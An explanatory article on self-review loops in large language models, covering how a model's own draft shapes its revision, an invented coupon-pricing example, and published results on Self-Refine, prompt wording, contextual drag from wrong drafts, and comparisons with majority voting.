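# When AI Models Review Their Own Work and Repeat Their Mistakes

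## What a self-review loop does and how it can fail

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and so do systems that write software or answer customers' questions. Because a model's first answer is often not its best, many of these systems have the model comment on its answer and revise it, once or several times. Researchers usually call this self-correction, which implies that the answer improves. The revised answer may be better, but it may also be worse or repeat the original mistake in more confident words. "Self-review loop" is a more neutral name for the procedure.

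### The draft becomes part of what the model reads

The ways such a loop can fail come largely from how the models write. As Jurafsky and Martin explain in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), a language model takes in text, called the context, and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every token, which may be only part of a word). The system uses these probabilities to pick one word, adds it to the end of the context and runs the model again. If the user asks who wrote *The Origin of Species*, "Charles" may be a likely first word of the answer. Once "Charles" is in the context, "Darwin" becomes the likely next word. The model therefore calculates each new word from its own earlier words as well as the user's.

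The same thing happens from one turn of a conversation to the next. According to *Context windows*, Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, a response is part of the context while the model is producing it and part of the input to the next turn. By default, recent Claude models also keep the "thinking" from earlier turns, which is the working the model writes out before it answers. So when a model is asked to review its answer, the context already contains that answer and, on those models, the reasoning behind it.

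Jurafsky and Martin point out that prompting changes only a model's context and the resulting activity in the network, not its weights, the numbers fixed in training. Asking a model to review its work therefore doesn't retrain it, and any difference between the first and second answers comes from new text in the context or from chance in word selection. Much of that new text is the draft. If the draft rests on a false assumption, the context for the review includes that assumption stated as fact, often followed by several lines of working that agree with it.

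### Draft, feedback, revision

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, divides the usual self-review loop into three stages. The model first writes an initial response, then uses the question and that response to produce feedback. In the refinement stage, it writes a new response based on the question, the old response and the feedback. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses one prompt for each stage. The model is asked to answer the question, review its answer for problems, and then answer the question again in light of the review.

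Some systems skip the written feedback and simply ask for a better version, which the survey calls direct refinement. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) use both forms in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* They use direct refinement for logic puzzles and word games, and add a separate critique for more open-ended reasoning, where it may expose particular gaps before the model rewrites. Other methods comment on each step of the reasoning as it appears instead of waiting for a finished answer. The loop can also repeat, with each revision serving as the next draft, as in the 2023 system Self-Refine. A repeating loop needs a stopping rule. Designers may set a maximum number of rounds or let the model stop when it finds nothing more to fix. In the second case, if the model mistakenly approves a draft, the review ends with the error still in place.

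Self-review rests on the hope, described by Kamoi and colleagues, that recognising an error is easier than avoiding one. This is plainly true of some problems. Stav and colleagues give the example of Boolean satisfiability, a kind of logic puzzle that asks for a set of true and false values meeting a long list of conditions. Finding such a set can be very hard, but checking a proposed one only requires going down the list. Huang and colleagues ask why a model that can correct its answer did not give the right one in the first place. The difference in difficulty between finding and checking is a good answer for the logic puzzle, but much less so for a question the model has misread, because checking a reading takes roughly the same skill as reading did.

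Self-review loops also differ in where the feedback comes from. Huang and colleagues use the term intrinsic self-correction for revision that relies only on the model's own judgement, without help from a tool, answer key, person or other model. External feedback is information from outside the model, such as a test result, a retrieved document or a human comment. The two are easy to confuse because they go by the same names. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of reasoning models in scientific work, describes "self-repair loops" in which a failed program's error log goes back to the model, and others in which a "proposer" writes and a "critic" objects. The critic may be a different model or the same model under different instructions. If it is the same model and no new information comes from outside, the loop is intrinsic, even if the two roles have different names.

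When a model fixes its program after reading an error message, it doesn't have to detect the error itself. Stav and colleagues note that gains of this kind do not necessarily show that a model can recognise its own mistakes. Kamoi similarly notes in *Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, in Communications of the ACM, that a model has to detect an error before it can correct it.

### A coupon, a discount and a wrong premise

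In this invented example, a model could miss its own mistake because the wrong answer looks plausible. An item costs $120, and the shop's terms say that a $20 coupon applies before a 30% discount. The right price is (120 − 20) × 0.7 = $70. Suppose the model takes the discount first. It subtracts 30% of $120, or $36, to get $84, and then subtracts the coupon to get $64. This is $6 too low because the model took 30% of $120 instead of $100.

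This is a premise error, a false assumption that later steps rely on, so those steps can be valid and the answer still wrong. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) call a fault within a step, such as a miscalculation or a logical inconsistency, a native error. They call a step that is valid in itself but relies on an incorrect earlier step an accumulation error. In the example, the decision to take the discount first is the native error. The subtraction 84 − 20 = 64 is an accumulation error, and checking the subtraction alone will not reveal the mistake.

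When the model reviews its answer, it might check only the arithmetic, confirm that 120 × 0.7 is 84 and that 84 − 20 is 64, and approve. Every statement in that review is true, but the review misses the error. The model can catch the error if it goes back to the shop's terms, finds the word "before", and compares it with the order of the steps. It is easier to check only the arithmetic because the sums are on the page, whereas the correct order of the steps depends on one word in the question. *When Verification Fails* (2026) raises the general possibility that a model may check the most salient requirement and accept its own wrong answer without testing the others.

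Giving the model a tool does not settle whether its answer is right. Suppose the model writes and runs a short program to compute the price. If the program multiplies by 0.7 and then subtracts 20, it will return 64 every time, even if those steps are in the wrong order. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju, 2026) makes the general point that running code establishes what the code does but not what it ought to do. In one of the paper's cases, a model reads "at most *n*" as "fewer than *n*". If the model writes a program based on that reading, the program's output will match an answer based on the same reading. The match looks like outside confirmation, but both results depend on the same misreading.

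External feedback therefore helps with a premise error only if it bears on the premise. A price from the shop's own till would help, as would a program written by someone who had read the terms correctly. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) includes this requirement in its definition of a verification loop, whose four stages are execute, observe, compare and correct. The observation has to come by a different route from the one that produced the result, because many defects are invisible to the process that created them. The comparison then has to be with the original instruction, since comparing $64 with the working in the draft would reveal no error.

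### What can happen to an answer

A review can have five outcomes, depending on whether the answer was correct before and after it.

| Before and after the review | In the coupon example | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Right, stays right | $70, then $70 | Right answer kept |
| Wrong, becomes right | $64, then $70 | Correction |
| Right, becomes wrong | $70, then $64 | Spoiling |
| Wrong, same answer | $64, then $64 | Rehearsal, if the review restates or defends the premise |
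| Wrong, different wrong answer | $66, then $64 | Rehearsal, if the wrong premise survives |

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, use the same five categories and call a review confirmatory when it leaves the answer unchanged, whether the answer is right or wrong. Other papers have different names for most of these categories. *Self-Contrast* (2024) uses "toxic" for the reflections that the table lists as spoiling. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, call a model "stubborn" when it stays wrong, although the word suggests a temperament and the evidence shows only an outcome.

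As an example of the last row, suppose the first draft also contained an arithmetic slip: the model calculated $120 less 30% as $86 and arrived at $66. The review fixes the slip and changes the answer to $64, but keeps the wrong order of steps. Whether a review counts as rehearsal depends on whether it keeps the wrong premise, which the answers alone do not always reveal. A study that records only the answers can therefore count rehearsal only roughly.

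Many evaluations report less than that. They give accuracy before the review, accuracy after it, and the difference. Only corrections and spoilings move this figure, and they move it in opposite directions. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, separates them with two rates. The recovery rate is the share of initially wrong answers that the review makes right, and the harm rate is the share of initially right answers that it makes wrong. If *a* is the accuracy before the review, then

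change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × recovery rate − *a* × harm rate.

The difference in accuracy before and after review can hide corrections and new errors that cancel out. Suppose the model in the invented example answers 100 pricing questions and gets 80 right at the first attempt. With a recovery rate of 40% and a harm rate of 10%, the review corrects 8 of the 20 wrong answers and spoils 8 of the 80 right ones, so accuracy stays at 80%. A review that approved every answer without reading it would also leave accuracy at 80%, but in this example 16 of the 100 customers get a different price.

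The formula also shows why a review that helps a weak model may hurt a strong one. With the same two rates, a model that starts with 50 right answers gains 20 and loses 5, while one that starts with 90 gains 4 and loses 9. The break-even starting accuracy is the recovery rate divided by the sum of the two rates, which here is 80%. Zhang highlights this effect in reasoning models that already answer most questions correctly, because even a small harm rate then applies to many right answers.

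A remedy for rehearsal, where the review changes too little, can worsen spoiling, where it changes too much, and vice versa. Yang and colleagues treat keeping right answers and fixing wrong ones as separate abilities, which they call confidence and critique. Telling the model to search harder for faults may make it drop the wrong $64 answer, but may also make it drop a correct $70. The request for a review is itself new text in the context, and it can suggest that something must be wrong. A sensible rule against spoiling is to keep the draft unless the model finds a specific fault and can show it against the wording of the question. That rule doesn't help with the $64 answer, because the model finds no fault when it reviews it. Fixing rehearsal requires a way to check the premise, such as the shop's terms, an outside fact, or a fresh answer that the model writes without seeing the draft.

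A review can also change how sure an answer sounds. Suppose the draft says the price is probably $64, and the review says the calculation has been double-checked and $64 is correct. The price is still wrong, but a customer now has more apparent reason to trust it. Researchers often describe this as a change in the model's belief. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) uses "belief" to mean the confidence a model expresses in its output, and leaves aside whether models hold beliefs as people do. That question is unsettled, and *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) describes a significant debate over it in computer science, cognitive science, philosophy and economics. Here, "belief" means only expressed confidence and implies nothing about inner states.

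## Self-Refine and the tests that removed the answer key

Self-Refine, an early and influential self-review loop, greatly improved the performance of OpenAI's GPT-4 on writing and coding tasks but made almost no difference in mathematics. Later researchers have argued mainly about the mathematics result. They disagree about whether a model can find errors in its own reasoning, and whether the experiments that seemed to show that it can gave the model outside help.

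### One model, three prompts

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, used a single model with no extra training and one prompt for each stage: draft, feedback and revision. If *x* is the question, *y*ₜ is draft number *t*, *f*ₜ is the feedback on it and *M* is the model, then

*f*ₜ = *M*(feedback prompt, *x*, *y*ₜ)

*y*ₜ₊₁ = *M*(revision prompt, *x*, *y*₀, *f*₀, …, *y*ₜ, *f*ₜ).

In Self-Refine, the context for each revision contains every earlier draft and comment, including any wrong premises. This history is meant to help the model avoid repeating its mistakes. The loop ran for at most four rounds and stopped earlier if the model judged that no more changes were needed.

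The prompts include examples of useful feedback, which identifies a specific fault and proposes a fix. In one example, the draft is a program that adds the numbers from 1 to *N* one at a time. The feedback is that the loop is slow and could be replaced with the formula *N*(*N* + 1)/2, which the revised program uses. How much specific feedback helps depends on the task. When ChatGPT rewrote reviews to reverse their sentiment, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. For making programs faster, the scores were much closer, at 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8.

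These were the results for GPT-4:

| Task | First draft | After Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Replying in a conversation | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Making programs faster | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| Making programs easier to read | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Inventing acronyms | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Writing a text with 20 to 30 given words | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Solving mathematics problems | 92.9 | 93.1 |

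The scores are all percentages, but they measure different things. The mathematics score is the share of problems solved, while the conversation score is how often judges preferred one version to the other. The human judges were the researchers, although they did not know which version was which.

Unlike GPT-4, GPT-3.5 had plenty of room to improve at mathematics, but its score stayed at 64.1%. Madaan and colleagues traced this to the feedback. For 94% of the mathematics answers, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good, yet about a quarter of its answers were wrong, so it must have approved most of the wrong ones. When the researchers told GPT-3.5 which answers were wrong and let it revise only those, its score rose to 68.9%.

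Self-Refine also examined 35 cases in mathematics and coding where the loop failed to improve the draft. The feedback proposed an unsuitable fix in 61% of them and gave the wrong location for the error in 33%. In the remaining 6%, the feedback was good but the model revised the draft badly.

### The answer key

Papers on other early methods reported larger gains in reasoning. Huang and colleagues re-examined two of these methods, RCI and Reflexion, and found that both had relied on the correct answers. In RCI, the experimenters checked each answer against the answer key and stopped the loop once an answer was right. The model therefore could not change a right answer to a wrong one, which guaranteed a harm rate of zero.

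Huang and colleagues ran the loop for up to two rounds, with and without the answer key. They used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems; CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge; and HotpotQA, whose questions require the model to combine several facts. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

| Model and test | First answer | After review, with the key | After review, without the key |
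|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Without the answer key, every gain turned into a loss. On CommonSenseQA, random guessing with the key could have produced most of the gain. The test offers five options per question, and GPT-3.5 got 24.2% of the questions wrong at first. Suppose a program used the key to find wrong answers and replaced each one with a random untried option. Up to two such guesses per question would fix half of the wrong answers and bring accuracy to 87.9% without any reasoning, compared with the 89.7% that GPT-3.5 reached with the key.

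Some of the losses are small. Every model except GPT-3.5 answered only 200 questions per test, or 100 for HotpotQA, so GPT-4's drop from 82% to 80% on CommonSenseQA amounts to four questions. Other losses are too large to put down to chance, such as the drop from 62.0% to 36.5% on GSM8K by Llama-2, an open model from Meta. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three-quarters of the GSM8K questions. When it changed an answer, it more often replaced a correct answer with a wrong one than fixed a mistake.

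The loop did sometimes correct a premise error. In one GSM8K problem, Christina invites 16 friends to a party and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of them won't come. Each bag costs $2. GPT-3.5 first subtracted the four absent guests and then multiplied the remaining 12 by 0.75, which counted the absences twice and gave $18. In its review, it multiplied the original 16 invitations by 0.75 and got the right answer, $24. However, it explained the correction wrongly, calling the figure of 0.75 bags per invited guest a mistake even though the question gave that figure.

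### What counts as a fair test

Even without an answer key, a poor first prompt can make a review look useful. In one Self-Refine task, the model was given 20 to 30 words to include in its writing. The original prompt did not clearly state that it had to use all of them, but in the feedback step it had to identify the missing words. With that prompt, GPT-3.5's first drafts covered 53.0% of the words, and a full review raised coverage to 61.1%. When Huang and colleagues added the instruction to use every word to the first prompt, first drafts covered 81.8%, and the review lowered coverage to 75.1%.

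Kamoi and colleagues turned such objections into criteria for a fair test. The review must not use information that nobody would have in practice, such as the correct answer. The first answer must also be the best the model can give with the resources available to the review. If the review can search the web, the model should be able to search while drafting. A tool that runs code is a reasonable exception, because there is nothing to run until the model has written a program. Researchers who claim that self-review beats other methods must compare it with strong alternatives that use a similar amount of computation.

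Kamoi and colleagues applied these criteria to work published up to May 2024 and found no major study in which a model's own prompted feedback improved its answers on general tasks. The exceptions were tasks where checking is unusually easy. For instance, a model that lists politicians born in New York can check each name separately. Self-Refine did not meet the criterion of a good first answer in mathematics, coding and dialogue, because some of its prompts for the first draft contained weak or wrong instructions or examples.

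### Does the wording explain the failures?

The survey's checklist also applies to negative results, so a researcher who reports that self-review fails should have used a good review prompt. *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues, 2024) argues that Huang and colleagues did not. One of the Huang prompts told the model to "find problems with your answer", which suggests that the answer has problems. In one example, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that you can find a snake in tall grass in a field. Told to find problems, it wrote that snakes also live in forests and changed its answer to "tropical forest". When asked to verify whether the response was the most appropriate one, it kept "field".

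Liu and colleagues compared the two wordings on six sets of questions. GPT-4's average accuracy fell from 89.1% to 80.5% with the "find problems" prompts and rose to 89.7% with neutral prompts. GPT-3.5's fell from 74.8% to 69.1% with the "find problems" prompts and rose to 75.9% with neutral ones. Wording therefore explains much of the damage in these tests. Neutral prompts helped mostly by not spoiling correct answers, since they raised accuracy above its starting level by only about half a point to one point for the four main models.

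Some models from the Qwen 2.5 family gained much more. The 14-billion-parameter version rose from 74.5% to 88.6% on GSM8K, but its first score was more than ten points below the 3-billion-parameter version's, which is odd for a larger model of the same family. Part of the gain may therefore be recovery from an unusually poor first attempt, which the fairness criteria are meant to exclude.

Their other explanation is temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model has probability *α* of judging its draft correct. At temperature *T* the probability becomes

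*α*^(1/*T*) / (*α*^(1/*T*) + (1 − *α*)^(1/*T*)).

If *α* is 0.8, the model approves the draft 80% of the time at temperature 1, about 94% of the time at 0.5, and almost always near zero. A low temperature makes the model give its more likely verdict more consistently, even if that verdict is to approve a wrong draft. In the experiments, higher temperatures hurt GPT-3.5's reviews but had little effect on GPT-4's. Huang and colleagues had already tested GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 at temperature zero, and accuracy still fell.

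Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) tested the reply under harder conditions in *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction*. They set the temperature to zero, avoided words such as "problem" and "wrong", and followed each answer with "Are you sure? Think and answer again." On 3,270 yes-or-no questions, accuracy fell for all seven models, including OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview.

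| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 83.6% | 78.7% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4o | 84.1% | 79.2% | 11.3% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 74.6% | 62.5% | 34.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 49.2% | 58.8% |

The recovery rates follow from these figures and the formula in the previous section. Llama-3.1-8B changed about 67% of its wrong answers and 59% of its right ones, so whether it changed an answer had little to do with whether the answer was right. O1-preview did better, changing about 37% of its wrong answers and 13% of its right ones. It still lost accuracy because it started with many more right answers than wrong ones.

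"Are you sure?" contains no negative word, but people often say it when they doubt an answer. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues measured how strongly each layer of Llama-3-8B favoured the right answer over the wrong one. The pattern after "Are you sure?" closely resembled the pattern after "You are wrong." Their result shows that removing openly negative words is not enough to make a request neutral, and that a user who innocently asks for a second look may get a worse answer. It does not refute the small gains that Liu and colleagues found with a different prompt.

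### Newer models on harder questions

Much of this evidence comes from models that are now several generations old. *MatSciBench* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides a more recent test, using 1,340 university-level problems from materials science textbooks. It tried self-review on the 1,025 problems without images, using five models that do not write long reasoning before they answer: GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, DeepSeek-V3, Kimi-K2 and Llama-4-Maverick. The review made 342 right answers wrong, about one in ten, and corrected 233 wrong answers, about one in seven.

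Accuracy fell for four of the five models. DeepSeek-V3 fell the most, from 67.0% to 62.8%. In about 70% of the answers that went from right to wrong, the model had objected to something correct. The loss was largest on easy questions, at 2.6 points, and smallest on hard questions, where more of the first answers were wrong, at 1.1 points.

Among the wrong answers that stayed wrong, 56.1% repeated the first answer and another 28.1% changed to a different wrong answer. One would expect rehearsal to produce repetition, although these counts alone cannot confirm that it did. When review succeeded, the models sometimes fixed more than arithmetic. Conceptual errors accounted for 24.2% of the corrections and misread questions for 15.2%, or about 35 answers across all five models. By comparison, letting the models write and run Python code raised accuracy for four of the five and left GPT-4.1's almost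 unchanged.

### What the same effort could buy

A review also uses computing time that could go towards fresh answers. The usual alternative is self-consistency, in which the model answers the same question several times independently and a program picks the most common answer. Huang and colleagues compared this with a debate in which three copies of GPT-3.5 read one another's answers and revised their own. With nine responses per question, the debate reached 83.0% on GSM8K and self-consistency reached 88.2%.

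Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, made a more thorough comparison. It tested seven methods on 150 questions from each of two mathematics tests, using small Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, although Mirzaei ran only four methods on the largest model. Mirzaei counted every token each method generated, including critiques, and estimated how well voting would do with the same number of tokens. No method was significantly better than voting in any of the 36 comparisons. Voting was significantly better in ten of them after correcting for multiple comparisons within each combination of model and test, and in two after a stricter correction across all 36.

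Self-Refine scored below the vote in all six comparisons. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the gap was 3.6 points on GSM8K and 6.3 on the harder MATH-500. Although Self-Refine used roughly five to six times as many tokens as a single worked answer, its accuracy was exactly the same in five of the six cases and lower in the sixth. It may have corrected as many answers as it spoiled, but five exact ties suggest that it mostly left the answers unchanged.

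With Reflexion, the model decides whether its answer needs another attempt. The smallest model approved its first answer to every question, although fewer than half of its answers on MATH-500 were right. Reflexion's score looked respectable for the compute it used because the model never reflected and answered each question only once, as it would have without the method. Accuracy alone would not have shown this.

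Another of Mirzaei's tests separates the model's judging from the extra text it requires. The model wrote eight answers and then chose the best one, and Mirzaei compared its choice with the most common answer among the eight. On the two smaller models, the most common answer scored 5 to 17 points higher. On the largest, the difference was no more than two points and could have been chance. The largest model chose the most common answer more often than the smaller models did, but when it chose a different one and either was right, it was usually the most common answer.

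These results cover small models and mathematics problems with a single right answer. They provide little evidence about the writing tasks where Self-Refine did best, because eight different emails have no majority answer. They also don't rule out a review that makes good use of earlier failures. According to the theoretical analysis in *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026), reflection can beat repeated sampling if the model uses failed attempts to learn where its reasoning went wrong. The model has to examine the whole chain of reasoning, including steps kept from earlier attempts, or it may keep restarting from a step that is already invalid.

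Bay and Yearick (2026) warn in *When More Sampling Hurts* that drawing more answers can lead to a worse result. A vote returns the most common answer, so it helps only if the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one. In the coupon example, if most fresh attempts take the discount first, the vote will return $64, and more attempts will only make that result more certain.

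## Experiments that put a wrong draft in front of the model

A model that repeats a wrong answer after reviewing it might have made the same mistake without seeing the draft. To find out whether a wrong draft lowers the model's accuracy, and by how much, researchers compare how often the model is right when it answers from scratch with how often it is right after reading the draft.

In 2023, Muru Zhang, Ofir Press and colleagues described how hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact, can "snowball" as one leads to the next. Later experiments plant errors on purpose so that researchers can control how many there are, who appears to have made them and whether the model gets a warning.

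### Contextual drag

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, tested 11 reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The eight tasks were four sets of competition mathematics problems, two tests of academic knowledge, a test of reading computer code and a number puzzle. They found that failed attempts in the context pull later answers towards similar errors, an effect they call "contextual drag".

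For each task, the drafts came from the three open-weight models with the best clean-slate scores, so that the errors would be plausible. The researchers kept only problems that these models sometimes solved and sometimes failed. On the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), that left 13 of the 30 problems. Each model answered each problem 16 times with no draft, 16 times with one wrong draft and 16 times with two. When the researchers included a draft, they told the model to go through it step by step, stop at the first fatal error, judge the draft "correct" or "incorrect", and then write a full solution. The model could reuse any sound ideas in the draft.

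The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the AIME 2025 problems. In the last column, the model saw one wrong draft but was not told to check it. The researchers ran this variant only on open-weight models.

| Model | Clean slate | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts | One wrong draft, no instruction to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.5 | 81.7 | 82.7 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2 | 90.4 | 92.3 | – |
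| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8 | 55.3 | 40.4 | 58.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 18.8 | 20.7 | 46.6 |
| Nemotron-32B | 78.4 | 61.5 | 51.0 | 62.5 |
| Nemotron-7B | 67.8 | 52.4 | 37.0 | 46.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8 | 31.3 | 31.3 | 34.1 |

The open-weight models typically lost 10 to 20 points in mathematics. The strongest proprietary models lost much less. With one wrong draft, GPT-5 went from 88.8% to 88.1% on the AIME 2024 problems and from 76.6% to 77.7% on a set from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). Gemini 3 Pro's score stayed the same on two of the four mathematics sets. Even GPT-5's loss of 5.8 points in the table is weak evidence, because the set has only 13 problems, and changing one of them from always right to always wrong would lower the score by 7.7 points.

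GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, fell 33 points, which is too much for that explanation to account for, but the wrong draft was not the only cause. When the prompt included the wrong draft without an instruction to check it, the model scored 46.6%, only about five points below its clean-slate score. Most of the fall therefore appeared only when the prompt also told the model to check the draft. Cheng and colleagues note that explicit checking makes responses longer, which can itself hurt performance. The instruction made little difference to most of the other models in the table, and it helped Nemotron-7B.

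Elsewhere, a wrong draft lowered accuracy substantially even without the instruction to check it. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, GPT-OSS-20B scored 47.0% with no draft, 26.7% with a wrong draft and 16.9% when it also had to check the draft. A model that was merely confused should score close to the 25% expected from random guessing, so 16.9% suggests that the draft steered the model towards a particular wrong option.

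A few weak models did slightly better with wrong drafts. On the HMMT 2024 problems, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 5.1% to 9.8% when given two wrong drafts. The drafts came from much stronger models, so they may have contained useful steps despite their wrong answers. Correct drafts generally raised scores a good deal, although models could still struggle when given more wrong drafts than right ones.

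Most models were given drafts written by other models. The AIME 2025 drafts came from GPT-OSS-120B and the two Nemotron models, so neither GPT-5 nor GPT-OSS-20B was given its own drafts, and the prompt did not name an author. The test therefore isolates the effect of a wrong solution in the context from any effect of authorship, and it doesn't show whether a model's own draft would do more or less harm.

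### How closely the new answer follows the draft

A lower score shows that the draft did harm, but the model's errors may be unrelated to those in the draft. Checking this requires a measure of how similar two solutions are, which is hard to define for a page of mathematics. Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24 instead. The player has to make 24 from four whole numbers between 1 and 13, using each number exactly once and only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

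Any attempt at this puzzle can be drawn as a tree, with the four numbers at the ends of the branches and an operation wherever two branches meet. The tree edit distance between two attempts is the smallest number of changes that turns one tree into the other, where each change inserts, deletes or relabels one node.

Take the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and suppose the wrong draft is ((1 + 2) + 3) + 4, which makes 10. Here are three possible new attempts:

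| New attempt | Result | Distance from the draft |
|---|---|---|
| ((1 + 2) + 3) − 4 | 2, wrong | 1 |
| ((1 + 2) + 3) × 4 | 24, right | 1 |
| ((1 × 2) × 3) × 4 | 24, right | 3 |

A short distance means only that the model kept most of the draft's structure. The new answer can still be correct, as the example shows.

For each puzzle, Cheng and colleagues measured how far the draft was from the answers the model gave without a draft and from those it gave after reading the draft. Across the models, the answers given after reading the draft were significantly closer to it. The prompt had allowed the models to reuse sound ideas, which might have explained the resemblance, but the difference remained when the researchers removed that permission. They found the same pattern with two drafts in the context, measuring the distance to the nearer one.

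Together with the lower scores, this is fairly good evidence that models reuse the structure of a wrong attempt even when writing a new one. The measure can't show which reused parts caused the new errors. It also depends on a puzzle whose solutions fit neatly into small trees, unlike a proof or a business plan.

### Telling the model that the draft is wrong

If the harm came only from a failure to notice the error, a warning should cure it. Cheng and colleagues rewrote the prompt to state repeatedly, in capital letters, that the draft's final answer was incorrect and that the model must not copy it. Separately, they went back to the original runs and picked out those in which the model had itself given the verdict "incorrect". These are the AIME 2025 scores in percent:

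| Model | Clean slate | Wrong draft | Wrong draft, labelled wrong | Wrong draft, where the model judged it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8 | 55.3 | 34.1 | 70.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 18.8 | 17.7 | 43.3 |
| Nemotron-32B | 78.4 | 61.5 | 71.4 | 80.6 |
| Nemotron-7B | 67.8 | 52.4 | 56.2 | 83.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8 | 31.3 | 46.9 | 53.7 |

The label recovered more than half of the loss for Nemotron-32B and Qwen3-32B, but had no effect on GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-OSS-120B did much worse with the label than without it, for no obvious reason. None of the five models got back to its clean-slate score.

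One reason may be that the label marked the answer as wrong but didn't show which step caused the error. In the coupon example, a model told that $64 is wrong still has to discover that it took the discount too early. It could recheck the subtraction or change something else and still keep the wrong order of steps. The draft also stays in the context even when it is labelled as wrong. In the Game of 24, the models' new answers were still closer to the labelled draft than their clean-slate answers had been.

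The label worked much better on MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test of general academic knowledge. Nemotron-32B scored 67.2% without a draft and 80.3% with a draft labelled wrong. Cheng and colleagues point out that this test depends more on knowledge than on reasoning. The format probably helped too, because telling the model that one option is wrong leaves it fewer to choose from.

The last column counts only the runs in which the model recognised that the draft was wrong, leaving out those in which it approved the draft or gave no clear verdict. In these runs, the Nemotron models beat their clean-slate scores. Some of that gain could come from the selection, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, because a model is more likely both to spot an error and to reach the right answer on a problem it understands well. The same selection should have favoured GPT-OSS-20B, but even when it recognised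 the error it scored 43.3%, well below its clean-slate score. On the HMMT 2024 problems it scored 16.4% against 40.2%.

### Refinement against voting

Cheng and colleagues also tested a real self-review loop, in which the model's own answer, right or wrong, became the draft for the next round. They ran it 16 times with GPT-OSS-20B. Average accuracy fell gradually from round to round, while the accuracy of a majority vote among the model's independent answers rose steadily with the number of answers.

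The difference fits the earlier results. In a vote, the model produces each answer independently, so an error in one attempt cannot affect the others. In the loop, every wrong draft goes into the context for the next attempt and makes another wrong answer more likely. Right drafts also help the next attempt, but for this model they evidently did not help enough to offset the harm from wrong ones. GPT-OSS-20B was also among the models that wrong drafts hurt most, so a less susceptible model might not decline in the same way.

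Extra attempts help much less if they all start from the same wrong draft. GPT-OSS-20B solved 83.1% of the AIME 2024 problems at least once in five tries when it started without a draft, but only 40.0% when its context contained one wrong draft.

### Cleaning the draft and training the model

The simplest remedy for a draft known to be wrong is to delete it and ask again, which is one argument for review in a fresh session. Usually nobody knows whether the draft is wrong, and deleting a good one would lose useful work. Cheng and colleagues therefore tried two remedies that keep the draft when it is useful.

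One approach was to have the model clean up the draft before using it. In one version, the model rewrote the draft and then solved the problem with the rewritten text in front of it. In another, it first wrote a general plan without seeing the draft, then kept only the draft's steps that seemed correct and fitted the plan, and then solved the problem. On GPQA, Qwen3-32B scored 57.6% with no draft and 22.7% with a wrong one. Rewriting the draft raised the score to only 27.0%, while filtering it through the plan raised it to 58.4%. Cheng and colleagues suggest that drag affects the rewriting too, because the model has the wrong draft in its context when it rewrites but not when it makes the plan.

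Filtering did not always work so well. On MMLU-Redux, the same model scored 39.1% with filtering, far below its clean-slate score of 70.6%. On the HMMT 2025 problems, GPT-OSS-20B did better with rewriting than with filtering. Both methods at least double the computation needed for an answer.

For the other remedy, the researchers built 80,000 training examples for GPT-OSS-20B, half with correct drafts and half with wrong ones. When the draft was wrong, the example paired a correct verdict with a solution the model had produced from scratch, to teach it to start again after finding an error. When the draft was right, the example reused the draft's answer.

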